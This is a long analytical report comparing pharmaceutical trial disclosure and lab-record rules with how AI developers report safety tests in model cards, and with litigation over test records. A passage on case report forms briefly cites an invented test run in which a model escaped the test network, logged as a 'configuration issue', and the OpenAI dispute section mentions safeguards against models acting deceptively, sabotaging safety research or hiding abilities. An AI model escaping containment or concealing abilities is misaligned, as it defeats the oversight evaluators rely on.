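### How lawsuits helped to reopen Study 329

Study 329, part of the paroxetine scandal, tested the drug on 275 teenagers with major depression in the 1990s. For eight weeks they took paroxetine, imipramine (an older antidepressant), or a placebo. The 2001 paper on the study presented paroxetine as safe and effective for teenagers.

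In 2004 New York's attorney general sued the manufacturer, now called GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), for consumer fraud, as *Sharing Individual Participant Data (IPD)* recounts. *Of Sophists and Spin-Doctors* reports that documents released in litigation showed a medical communications company had drafted the paper from a summary of the study report, with limited input from the named authors. The authors have denied that anyone ghostwrote it. GSK also had to post the results of all its trials online, and Sugarman, Loree and colleagues (2014) used these results to assemble a complete set of paroxetine trials for *The Efficacy of Paroxetine and Placebo in Treating Anxiety and Depression*. GSK's 2012 settlement was for $3 billion and partly concerned the promotion of paroxetine for teenagers.

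Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues then reanalysed the trial in *Restoring Study 329* (2015). They had the original protocol and the study report, which were already public. After negotiations, GSK also gave them remote access to about 77,000 pages of case report forms, on which doctors had recorded what happened to each patient.

The reanalysis followed the protocol wherever the paper had departed from it. The protocol named two primary and six secondary outcomes, and paroxetine did not do significantly better than placebo on any of them. On the main depression scale, scores fell by 10.7 points with paroxetine and 9.1 with placebo, a difference of 1.6 points. The protocol had set 4 points as the smallest difference that would matter to patients.

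The only significant results in the 2001 paper were for four outcomes that were not in the protocol. According to the study report, these outcomes came from an analysis plan written about two months before anyone knew which patients had taken which drug. That would make the results more credible, but Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of the plan and never received any.

The study report was more complete than the paper but still not neutral. It compared each of the two drugs with placebo on 28 measures, in two versions of the data, for a total of 112 comparisons. If neither drug did anything, one would expect five or six of these to reach significance by chance, so readers needed the protocol to tell which comparisons mattered.

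The case report forms mattered most for side effects. Le Noury's team read the forms for 34% of the patients and decided that the company had put some events in the wrong category, such as suicidal events listed as "mood lability". They concluded that the drug had increased suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Events in an AI test could easily be miscategorised in the same way. In the earlier example of run 212, only the transcript would show that the "configuration issue" was an escape from the test network.

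Le Noury and colleagues also had competing interests. They disclose that one of them had been an expert witness against GSK in paroxetine cases, and that a law firm had paid another to analyse GSK documents. But they posted detailed data tables and their code, so readers can check the reanalysis. GSK disputes that the original paper was false, and told them that it "accurately reflects the honestly-held views of the clinical investigator authors".

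Scientific publishing was slow to correct the record on its own. The journal first put a warning on the paper on September 30, 2025, ten years after the reanalysis and three weeks after a lawyer sued the journal's owner and publisher to force a retraction, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025). Gizmodo reported that a judge later dismissed the suit.

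### Good Laboratory Practice and the problem of bisphenol A

Fraud at a testing company led to the strictest rules on laboratory records. In the 1970s, Industrial Bio-Test was one of the largest private laboratories in the US, and manufacturers used its animal tests to show that pesticides and other chemicals were safe. Investigators found that it had falsified data. Three of its staff were convicted in 1983 and sentenced to prison, and the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told 235 chemical companies to re-examine more than 4,000 tests. The fraud cast doubt on 15% of the pesticides approved in the US.

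The FDA issued its Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) rules in 1978, and the EPA followed in 1983. Many countries now have similar rules. A GLP laboratory must work from a written plan and standard procedures, document staff training, calibrate its equipment, and record who did what. It must also keep the raw data for inspectors to audit. The aim is to let an outsider reconstruct the whole study from the archive.

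GLP makes it much harder to invent a result, but there was a bitter dispute over whether it also makes a study sound. The dispute concerned bisphenol A, a chemical in plastic bottles and food can linings that acts like a weak oestrogen. By 2008 the FDA, in a draft assessment, and the European Food Safety Authority had judged it safe at the levels people normally take in, relying mainly on a few industry-funded GLP studies. Hundreds of academic studies had reported harm to animals at low doses, but most did not follow GLP.

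Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2008) object in *Why Public Health Agencies Cannot Depend on Good Laboratory Practices* that GLP covers record-keeping but not the quality of the design, the skill of the technicians, or whether the methods are sensitive or up to date.

Their best examples involve positive controls, which are substances known to cause the effect under study. Researchers include them to check that a test can detect that effect. In two of the GLP studies, the positive control had no effect, which normally means that the experiment failed. A third study used a strain of rat that, according to its critics, showed such effects only at more than 100 times the dose of synthetic oestrogen in a contraceptive pill. A test on those rats might well have missed the effects of a weaker chemical.

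Rochelle Tyl, who led two of the criticised studies, answered in *Basic Exploratory Research versus Guideline-Compliant Studies Used for Hazard Evaluation* (2009). She argues that academic studies are often small, inject the chemical instead of feeding it to the animals, and measure early changes without checking whether they lead to disease. Larger studies had not reproduced some of the low-dose findings. She says her own mice needed a high dose of oestrogen to show an effect because they ate it in their food, which is also how people take in bisphenol A. As for the rats, a US government programme had detected the effects of oestrogens in the same type.

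Becker, Janus and colleagues (2009), in *Good Laboratory Practices and Safety Assessments*, replied for five trade associations, including the American Chemistry Council, which had funded Tyl's work. They concede that GLP should not be the only criterion for accepting a study, but they think it deserves extra weight because an agency can inspect the raw data and reach its own conclusions, whereas a journal's reviewers almost never see them. In their response, *Good Laboratory Practices*, Myers, vom Saal and colleagues (2009) accept the original purpose of GLP, which was to make fraud less likely. The disagreement is therefore narrower than the two sides' tone suggests. It is mainly about how far good records can make up for doubts about a study's design.

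The records can settle disputes like the one over Tyl's mouse study. The prostates of untreated males in that study weighed over 70 mg on average, while other laboratories reported about 40 mg. Her critics suspected that her staff had weighed other tissue along with the prostate. She answered that prostates grow with age and that microscope slides showed no stray tissue. The paper gave the animals' age as about 14 weeks. Myers and colleagues report that she told one hearing they were six months old and another that they were five months old, and that she confirmed the paper was wrong.

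GLP did not prevent that error from being published. However, a GLP archive should contain the dates on which each mouse was born and killed, so an inspector could quickly work out the age. The inspector couldn't tell from the archive whether the mice were sensitive enough for the test. That takes experiments by other laboratories, and Myers and colleagues complain that GLP studies are rarely repeated.

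McCarty, Borgert and Mihaich (2012), in *Information Quality in Regulatory Decision Making*, conclude that neither GLP nor peer review is enough to establish that a study is sound. That seems right. GLP can show that a laboratory did what it reported, and peer review can catch some poor designs but seldom fraud.

Regulators have since changed their minds about bisphenol A, but the dispute continues. The safe limits they have proposed since 2006 differ by a factor of 250,000, according to *Controversy on health-based guidance values for bisphenol A*, an analysis by a German scientific commission. The European authority based its 2023 limit on a study of immune cells in mice. The commission criticises that choice because the study's raw data have problems and nobody knows whether the change in those cells harms health. A regulator that insists on perfect records may ignore important findings,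 but if it drops the requirement, it may have to rely on findings it can't check.

AI evaluations have the same weakness. A developer could keep every transcript of its cyberattack test and still have used poor prompts, outdated tools or tasks with broken grading. Testers could add a positive control by running the test on a model already known to carry out such attacks. If that model also scores close to zero, the test is too weak to detect the ability.

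### What made the regulators' files fuller

Regulators' files are more complete than journal papers partly because they include advance plans and raw data. Companies must also submit bad results along with good ones, and GLP adds laboratory inspections. A company that leaves something out could lose the approval it needs to sell the drug, and the men from Industrial Bio-Test went to prison. The threat of losing approval is probably a much stronger deterrent than the fines for missing registry results, which the FDA has never imposed.

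The AI rules contain some of these conditions.

| Condition | Drug applications and GLP studies | EU Code of Practice | California and New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory submission | Trials that support an application | All relevant evaluation results | Published summaries only |
| Plan filed before the test | Yes | Risk thresholds, but no plan for each test | Safety framework, but no plan for each test |
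| Raw data | Yes | At least five random samples per relevant evaluation, more on request | No |
| Inspection | Laboratory inspections and reanalysis by the agency | AI Office can ask for more samples and records | No routine access to logs |
| Penalty for omission | Possible loss of approval; prison for fraud | Fines for incomplete or misleading answers to formal requests | Fines if the omission makes a statement misleading |

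The EU comes closest, but its samples are a poor substitute for raw data. In the invented cyberattack test, nobody could recalculate the score from five of the 500 runs. If 90 of the 500 runs succeeded, a random sample of five would have roughly a 37% chance of containing no successes. Illinois will require audits, which could provide the inspection that is missing in the US, but only if auditors see the logs.

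Companies also wrote most of the older drug files for regulators who kept them confidential, and may have been franker because they didn't expect doctors, journalists or plaintiffs to read them. The disclosures improved the evidence on existing drugs, but later reports may have become more guarded, and none of these studies compares reports written before and after outsiders began to obtain them.

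Turner's team could compare the FDA's reviews with journal papers only because the public could get the reviews online or on request. The EU's AI Office must keep the reports it receives confidential, so outsiders would struggle to compare them with model cards.

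## What do AI model cards report, and what do they leave out?

For most AI models, the public learns about the developer's safety tests only from the model card. Researchers who studied these cards found that developers usually publish scores but leave out much of what a reader would need to check them. Most of the gaps they found are older than California's and New York's laws, so those laws can't have caused them. Nobody seems to have measured whether cards have improved or worsened since the first of these laws took effect.

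### From a research proposal to a legal document

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019, while at Google. They wanted each trained model to come with a short document that explained its intended uses and how well it worked for different groups of people. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes how the idea then moved with Mitchell and her colleagues to Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The site adopted a standard card in which the sections on bias, risks and limitations were optional.

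Chae and colleagues looked at the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) in January 2026 and found a card for 498 of them, and fields specifically about safety for 376. But many safety sections contained only general warnings, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", and didn't describe a test or a failure. The number of safety-related words in a card depended mostly on who had developed the model, and hardly at all on how many people had downloaded it. Demand from users therefore doesn't seem to be pushing developers to write fuller cards, although word count is a crude measure of quality.

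Some companies that build the most powerful models have turned the card into a much longer report on dangerous abilities. Anthropic devoted 16 pages of its Claude Opus 4 card to chemical, biological and similar weapons and reported more than ten evaluations, according to the July edition of the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The same comparison lists no tests of this kind for R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

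Other widely used products have no public card. *Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) covers 14 popular image and video generators and lists Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma among those without one. Of the public cards, only those for OpenAI's Sora models had sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards they haven't described publicly.

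Since January 2026, a card can also serve as the transparency report that SB 53 requires. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, explains that the state trusts companies to choose their safety practices and disclose the evidence because they have most of the technical expertise, while officials verify their claims. But officials have no routine access to the logs, so much of that checking has to start from the card.

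### How 24,000 runs become eight numbers

Suppose a developer runs each of 12 tests of dangerous abilities 500 times on each of four successive versions of a model, for a total of 24,000 runs. If there are three defensible ways to score each test, as in the invented cyberattack example, the developer can calculate 12 × 4 × 3 = 144 scores. Its model card reports eight of them, each from a different test of the final version. The developer may have had good reasons to leave out the other 136, but readers can't judge those reasons unless the developer explains them.

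Some results don't exist because the developer chose not to run the test. The Future of Life Institute's November 2025 edition noted that Anthropic had tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for biological risks but not for chemical ones. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), which covers a model for biology research, omits results on abilities outside biology. OpenAI's stated reason was that the model was built from GPT-5.5, had comparable abilities in other fields and had received the same safety training. This is a sensible way to save work, and readers can see what is missing and why. But extra training in one field can sometimes change a model's behaviour in others, and only a test would show whether that had happened.

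The developer chooses which version of the model to report results for. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, warn about model cards that give results only for a model with safeguards on, because refusals can make the model look less dangerous than it is.

The format of a test can also hide an improvement between models. For its 2025 o3 model card, OpenAI tested models on questions about laboratory problems in virology, each with one correct answer to pick from a list. Both o3 and the older o1 scored 59%, so the new model seemed no better. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares this with a later test by SecureBio, which wrote the questions. That version required the models to find every correct answer, which is much harder, and o3 scored 44% against 35% for o1. Scores on the easier version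 had probably reached their ceiling. OpenAI did state which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommended method only after the card came out, so this looks like an honest choice that happened to hide an improvement in a dangerous skill.

A score can also be hard to interpret if the developer leaves out a relevant comparison. Google's card for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model with earlier Gemini models on chemistry and biology tests, but not with human experts. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores from other publications, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three tests and roughly the same on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of the virology questions. The original card showed that the model was improving, but not that it had reached expert level on these tests.

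Some model cards leave out results for individual questions because the developer never received them. SecureBio, for example, gives companies only summary statistics from its private tests. This keeps the tests useful by preventing companies from training a model to pass particular tasks.

Results can also disappear between one card and the next. In its *GPT-5* card, OpenAI described its standard test for forbidden content as "relatively saturated", because recent models passed it almost perfectly. It therefore introduced a harder test, built from cases that its models had handled badly. The new test is more informative, but readers can't compare its scores with those from the old one.

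OpenAI changed the safety categories in its *GPT-5.5 Instant* card but still reported where scores had fallen. It merged "harassment" into "hate" and renamed "violence" as "gore", told readers about both changes, and listed older models' scores under the new headings. Six of the eight safety scores were lower than the previous model's. OpenAI marked the declines for gore (from 0.867 to 0.703) and sexual content (from 0.857 to 0.806) as statistically significant. The score for hate fell more than the score for sexual content, from 0.904 to 0.827, but OpenAI didn't mark that decline as significant. A larger decline may not be statistically significant if the test has fewer questions, so a missing mark doesn't mean that the model stayed the same.

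### What reviewers found missing

STREAM is a checklist for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. McCaslin and colleagues wrote it after consulting 23 experts from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Its 28 criteria cover the threat the test addresses, the questions and grading, the elicitation, the model's scores, the human comparison, and the developer's interpretation of the results. The criteria apply only to the quality of the reporting, so a bad test can get full marks if the developer describes it completely.

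Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to the spring 2025 model cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were among the most detailed at the time. For most of the tests, two reviewers independently scored each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or not satisfied, then settled their disagreements with the third reviewer. If a developer withheld a detail for security reasons but an independent body vouched for it, the reviewers counted it as reported.

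For their best-documented tests, OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied, and Anthropic 11 of 23. Google met no more than 5 of 19 for any test. But the companies left out different things, so each could have improved its card a lot by including what the others reported. Of the 23 criteria, 16 were at least partly met by at least one company.

None of the cards met the other seven criteria. No card gave a sample question, fully described the elicitation, or specified what result would have changed the developer's conclusion about the model's danger. The last omission leaves the most room for outcome switching.

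All three reviewers had helped write STREAM, and judging whether a card meets a criterion is partly subjective. They sent their assessments to the companies for comment, which reduces the risk of mistakes. Their sample of three good cards can't represent the industry, and they noted that some companies hadn't published a card for their flagship model.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) covers far more models in much less depth. Its system collects published test results from leaderboards, testing software and other sources, and flags missing information. It held about 102,000 results for 5,816 models. For each combination of model, benchmark and measure, the system checks whether the record gives the temperature and the maximum output length. For agents, it also checks for a description of how the test was run and what limits applied.

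Of about 50,000 combinations, 96.5% lacked at least one of these items. None of the records for agents included both the description and the limits. In 180 cases, both a developer and an outside group had reported a model's result on the same benchmark. The developers' records in those cases included none of the basic settings, while the outside groups' records included 16.6% of them on average.

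These figures probably overstate how much developers leave out. A setting can be missing from the database because the developer never published it, or because the software that collected the result missed it in a long PDF. EvalEval's *A reporting layer over evaluation infrastructure*, the project's live website, now gives 78% instead of 96.5%, from a collection more than twice as large. Developers may have become more open, or the newly added results may come from sources that were already better documented.

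The database also shows that outsiders rarely check scores. 98.2% of the pairs of models and benchmarks had results from only one party. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. Different settings could explain many of these differences, but readers can't tell without knowing them.

### Companies' scores over time

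The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on how much they disclose about topics ranging from training data to the effects of their products. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 41. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14.

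Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The team rewrote many of its questions and added companies that were less open, such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI. However, the scores of companies already in the index also fell, including Amazon's by 2 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Meta's by 29. Some companies had stopped publishing information they used to publish. Even AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, no longer disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training.

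Companies report that they ran safety tests more reliably than they report the details. Wan and colleagues found that companies usually disclose a wide range of evaluations but often give too little information for anyone to repeat them. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and such overlap can inflate scores.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid a bad ranking but have little to gain from a top one. That is evidence against the theory that withholding information looks bad, which predicts that the most open companies would gain from publishing more.

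Companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than those that didn't. But most of the difference came from areas such as usage policies rather than from how companies reported tests. More open companies may also have been more willing to sign.

### When companies run tests, in their own words

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, studied tests for issues such as bias, privacy, harmful content and environmental impact. They examined 186 reports that developers published when releasing a model and 248 later sources, most of them from outsiders. On each of seven topics, they scored a report 0 if it had no evaluation, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result.

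Developers' reports scored 0.77 on average, and outside studies scored 2.64. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the team found outside studies by searching for evaluations of each topic but included developers' reports whether or not they covered it. Still, the scores show that developers leave most of these topics out. Only 15 of their 186 reports (about 8%) covered the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content.

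Reporting on some topics has declined. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its most recent one. Reporting on environmental impact fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had reported it before, so the decline can't be due only to a lack of methods.

The team also interviewed ten people from companies and non-profits that develop models. One company interviewee said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The same person said the company plays down bias in the current political climate. Another interviewee, asked about the environment, thought companies "don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything".

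The ten interviews suggest that a legal duty can make companies run tests they would otherwise skip, but that fear of public embarrassment can keep them from disclosing the results, even where no law punishes bad ones. The interviews weren't about dangerous abilities, and ten are too few to show how common these attitudes are.

### Two disputes over OpenAI's cards

In February 2026, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* card, the company rated the model "High" for cybersecurity risk as a precaution. It had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level, but it couldn't rule this out.

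This cautious rating led to the first public allegation that a company had broken SB 53. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, pointed out that OpenAI's safety framework required special safeguards for models rated High, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. OpenAI didn't appear to have put these safeguards in place. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published frameworks, so the watchdog argued that OpenAI had broken the law.

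*OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied. The company conceded that the wording of its framework was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the model card for GPT-5.3-Codex. According to the card, the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cybersecurity risk with the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI had concluded from indirect tests and expert judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure it.

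The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public rankings for completing tasks independently, and that OpenAI should have clarified its rules before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, didn't find the wording ambiguous at all. California's Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Outsiders can't tell from the card whether OpenAI settled on its reading of the rule before seeing the results, because it published the reading together with the results that made it matter. The same problem would arise if a drug company explained its choice of primary outcome only in the paper on the trial. OpenAI may always have read its framework this way, and dated internal notes could show that. The logs of its indirect tests would help with the separate question of how independently the model could work.

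The second dispute is about risk tiers missing from the cards. In May 2026, OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which divides risks into cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over AI. The company is supposed to place each new model in one of three tiers for each kind of risk. But the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra, released between June and September, don't mention the tiers, as Nolan and Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. The Midas Project has now accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year.

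OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and had given Astra the highest cybersecurity rating, "critical". It said the new framework shows how its practices fit particular legal requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the older framework has no category for loss of control, so the cards lacked an assessment of a risk that OpenAI itself had been warning about.

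OpenAI might have assigned the tiers internally without publishing them in the cards, in which case its records would contain the missing assessments. If it didn't assign them, the case would fit Michael Power's account of organisations that write documents for inspectors and manage their work in other ways. OpenAI describes the new framework as "focused on specific regulatory obligations".

OpenAI got into trouble in both disputes because it had published specific promises and a cautious rating, which outsiders could compare. This creates an awkward incentive for developers to write vaguer frameworks and more optimistic cards, which would have given the Midas Project less evidence.

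### Why results go missing

Each likely reason for leaving a result out of a model card should produce a different pattern of omissions. People who distrust AI companies tend to assume that a missing result was a bad one, but that is only one of the possible reasons.

| Reason | Typical omission | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Security | Sample questions about weapons, detailed elicitation methods | Dangerous details are missing whatever the score was |
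| Protecting the test | Results for individual questions | The outside tester withholds them, not the developer |
| Trade secrets | Prompts and tools that improve performance | The score is there, but not the method that rivals could copy |
| Cost or haste | Temperature, number of runs, human comparison | Harmless details are missing for good and bad results alike |
| Reputation | Bias, environmental costs | Reporting declines when a topic becomes embarrassing |
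| Legal caution | Bad results on risks that a law or lawsuit covers | Omissions increase mainly where legal exposure increases |

Haste and the work that fuller reporting takes probably explain many of the gaps. A temperature setting is neither dangerous nor embarrassing, so developers have little reason to hide it, yet their records usually lack it. McCaslin and colleagues point out that companies prepare cards on tight commercial schedules, with several teams working under intense time pressure. Developers also can't report results that nobody has read. In August 2026, a group of state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI about an intrusion involving its models. Their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026) quotes a report, based on four people familiar with the company's practices, that OpenAI's evaluations produce so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up.

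Security is a better explanation for why model cards omit sample questions and elicitation methods from tests on biological weapons, but developers can still publish some of this information. Reed and colleagues suggest blacking out the name of a virus in a sample question, as OpenAI has done before. For elicitation methods, which may be dangerous and commercially valuable, they suggest showing the details to an independent body and printing its statement in the card.

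None of these studies identifies a result that a developer left out of a card because of legal advice. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues think that fear of legal harm discourages reporting, and they recommend protecting developers who report in good faith. However, most of their evidence comes from topics where the interviewees mentioned politics, reputation and a lack of staff or methods. Legal caution is also the hardest reason to detect, since a company that leaves out a result to avoid liability is unlikely to record its reason.

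### Did cards change after January 2026?

Most of the studies come too early to answer this. Reed and colleagues reviewed cards from spring 2025. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues stopped collecting data in October 2025, and the latest transparency index came out that December. Chae and colleagues took their sample ten days after SB 53 took effect, and most of the models in it were released before the law took effect. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) is recent enough. In it, the institute praises Anthropic's elicitation and OpenAI's use of outside testers, but it grades the companies' overall conduct and doesn't compare their earlier and later cards.

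OpenAI's recent cards give mixed evidence on whether the law affects what the company discloses. It reported significant declines in the safety of GPT-5.5 Instant, something a very cautious lawyer might have advised against. It also warned in its card for the *GPT-5.6 August Update* that error rates on its deliberately difficult test are "not representative of average production traffic". That caveat is accurate and helps readers, and would also be useful in court. Neither card shows what OpenAI would have written without the law.

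A proper comparison would start with every card that large developers published from, say, 2024 to 2026. For each new card, researchers would list the tests in the developer's previous card and record whether each one was kept, replaced with a stated reason, or dropped. They could use STREAM to score how much detail each card gives. They would learn little from a card's length, since newer models need more tests.

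Anyone measuring SB 53's effect on model cards would also need to look at tests that the law affects less. Its rules on misleading statements concern catastrophic risk and a developer's own safety framework, so results on bias from the same cards could serve as a comparison. Suppose the number of catastrophic risk tests in a developer's cards fell by 30%, from 20 to 14, while the number of other tests fell by 10%, from 30 to 27. The difference would suggest that the law had discouraged the developer from testing or reporting. If both had fallen by 30%, haste or a new format would be a more likely explanation. The comparison would work less well for topics such as self-harm, where lawsuits may also make developers cautious.

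Hedging is harder to measure because a simple count would combine statements like "we cannot rule out that the model is dangerous" with statements like "these results may overstate the danger". Legal caution should lead to more hedges of the second kind, but OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.3-Codex rested on a hedge of the first kind. People who don't know each card's date would have to sort the hedges by hand, or at least check a computer's sorting.

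Another problem with counting unfavourable findings is that more capable models produce more of them. A card from late 2026 could contain twice as many as one from 2025 and still omit a larger share. Researchers could instead check how many of the unfavourable findings that outside testers published about each model also appear in the developer's card. Turner's team similarly compared journal papers with the FDA's files.

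Even a careful study could detect only a large change. If six developers each published eight cards, the effective sample would be closer to six than to 48, because cards from the same company are so alike. The EU's powers to fine developers also began in August 2026, which makes it harder to separate the effects of the two laws. *Silent Revision* (2026) measures undisclosed changes to developers' safety frameworks, and researchers could adapt its approach to cards. They would need saved copies of every version, because developers can edit a card after publishing it.

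## Does the risk of lawsuits change what AI companies test and write down?

Court files and lawyers' published advice suggest that the risk of lawsuits changes how companies word their records and who gets to read them. These sources sometimes reveal that a lawyer advised a developer to leave something out, which a model card won't. The evidence that the risk of lawsuits stops companies from running tests is much weaker, and nobody seems to have measured either effect at a company that builds the most powerful AI models.

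### How a log reaches a court or an agency

In the US, a company must preserve relevant records once it can reasonably expect a lawsuit. Its lawyers usually send staff a "legal hold", an instruction to stop deleting certain material. If criminals had used the model from the invented cyberattack test to harm someone, the hold would cover the log of the 500 runs, the scoring code, drafts of the model card and the engineers' messages. *Your AI Prompts Aren't 'Thinking'* (Cox and Dabdoub, 2026) warns companies that their legal holds are out of date if they omit AI prompts, outputs and logs.

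Before that point, a company can delete most records unless a specific law requires it to keep them. Since California's and New York's frontier AI laws don't cover transcripts, a developer that foresaw no lawsuit or investigation could delete them after 90 days.

During discovery, requests must be proportionate to what is at stake, and a company has to hand over only what it possesses or controls. If an outside evaluator holds the only copy of a log, as can happen under the EU's code, the plaintiff may have to subpoena the evaluator.

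A company that withholds a document as privileged must list it, with its author, recipients, date and subject. Favro writes in *Lessons from the OpenAI Litigation on Safeguarding Privileged Information* that the other side often challenges these lists. A judge may then read the documents in private. Some companies claim privilege too broadly, and one litigant claimed it over a picture of a toilet.

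The log may stay confidential even if the company loses. Courts often let the parties mark sensitive documents as confidential, so the plaintiff's lawyers and expert witnesses may be the only outsiders who read them. Discovery can therefore cost a developer a lot without helping researchers, unless the documents come out later, as some did in the litigation over paroxetine.

Government agencies can demand records without suing. In October 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. It reportedly wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). California's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI after a series of incidents involving its models (CBS News, *California attorney general subpoenas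 OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*). Agencies would have an obvious reason to request logs of tests that went wrong.

Records that a company gives to an agency may also reach private plaintiffs. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain that courts disagree about whether a company can show a privileged document to a regulator and still withhold it from everyone else. A cautious lawyer would therefore hesitate to volunteer a privileged evaluation log to an agency, even if the agency could use it to prevent harm.

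### Why Workday's bias tests stayed secret

The most detailed federal ruling on whether test records can be privileged concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform, and every application failed. He sued Workday, alleging that its AI screening tools discriminated against him because of his race, age and disabilities. The case has since become a nationwide action.

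Workday had tested its tools for bias, and in 2025 the plaintiffs in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (Northern District of California) asked for its internal data and audit documents. According to the court's 2025 order, Workday replied that even the underlying data counted as its lawyers' work, because the lawyers had to curate it. The judge asked both sides for fuller arguments. In April 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to order Workday to hand over the data, code and test results.

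The plaintiffs mainly argued that privilege protects what clients and lawyers tell each other, but not the underlying facts. Data scientists had written the test code, and the plaintiffs said regulations, not lawyers, had determined what to test. In their view, a company couldn't make technical work privileged by assigning a lawyer to a data file.

The plaintiffs also argued that Workday had waived any privilege. According to Houston Harbaugh's *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, they accused the company of advertising its bias testing in an "AI Fact Sheet", failing to keep its audit data from 2023 and 2024, and showing data from one set of tests to an external auditor.

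On May 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled for Workday. She relied on the company's assurances that its lawyers had curated the data, that the overall purpose was to get legal advice rather than run the business, and that it had not submitted the data to a regulator. Workday had also restricted access to people who needed the material to give legal advice. An in-house lawyer supported these claims in a detailed declaration.

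Beeler agreed that facts aren't privileged, but she held that these records could reveal the lawyers' thinking. Suppose lawyers pick 10,000 job applications out of a million and compare the results for applicants over and under 40. The applications are facts, but the choice of those 10,000 and of that comparison could show what the lawyers were worried about.

Favro reports in *AI Governance* that the judge found the tests had "probative value", even if they weren't the best evidence of discrimination. So the plaintiffs lost access to relevant records only because of how Workday had organised the testing.

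Beeler held that Workday did not waive privilege by mentioning "the mere existence of its bias testing outside of litigation" in the fact sheet, as Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday had not argued in court that its tools were unbiased. Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers, warns that a company that uses good test results in its defence risks having to produce the data behind them.

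The plaintiffs did win one category of records, Workday's filings to regulators. Workday uses its own AI tools to hire staff, and US employers of its kind must report the makeup of their workforce to the government. Beeler ordered Workday to produce its filings to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission and the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, finding them relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities between groups.

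The plaintiffs could try to repeat the bias tests themselves, but they would need data on applicants. Beeler refused to make Workday produce its customers' data because Workday's contracts gave it no legal right to obtain that data on demand. Some customers responded to the plaintiffs' subpoenas by saying that Workday was the right place to ask. Beeler encouraged everyone to reach an agreement.

On June 24, District Judge Rita Lin called Beeler's decision "well-reasoned and not clearly erroneous or contrary to law". That standard of review is deferential, and other judges don't have to follow the ruling. A company with sloppier records or a less convincing declaration could still lose.

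### Could a developer keep a safety test secret?

OpenAI had much less success in a New York copyright lawsuit, where it claimed privilege over a spreadsheet of prompts and outputs. Its employees and lawyers had produced the spreadsheet after its in-house lawyers asked them to work together on copyright compliance. In October 2025, the court found that the spreadsheet was an ordinary business document. It had no label marking it as privileged or confidential and no comments from the lawyers. Two entries suggested contacting a lawyer, but the court did not consider them enough to make the document privileged.

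OpenAI also tried to withhold internal Slack messages about technical risks, model safety and training. Favro reports that the court ordered the company to produce most of them. In some of the safety messages, employees considered ignoring legal advice, but these messages weren't privileged because the employees didn't say what the advice was. The court protected a few passages that repeated earlier advice from lawyers.

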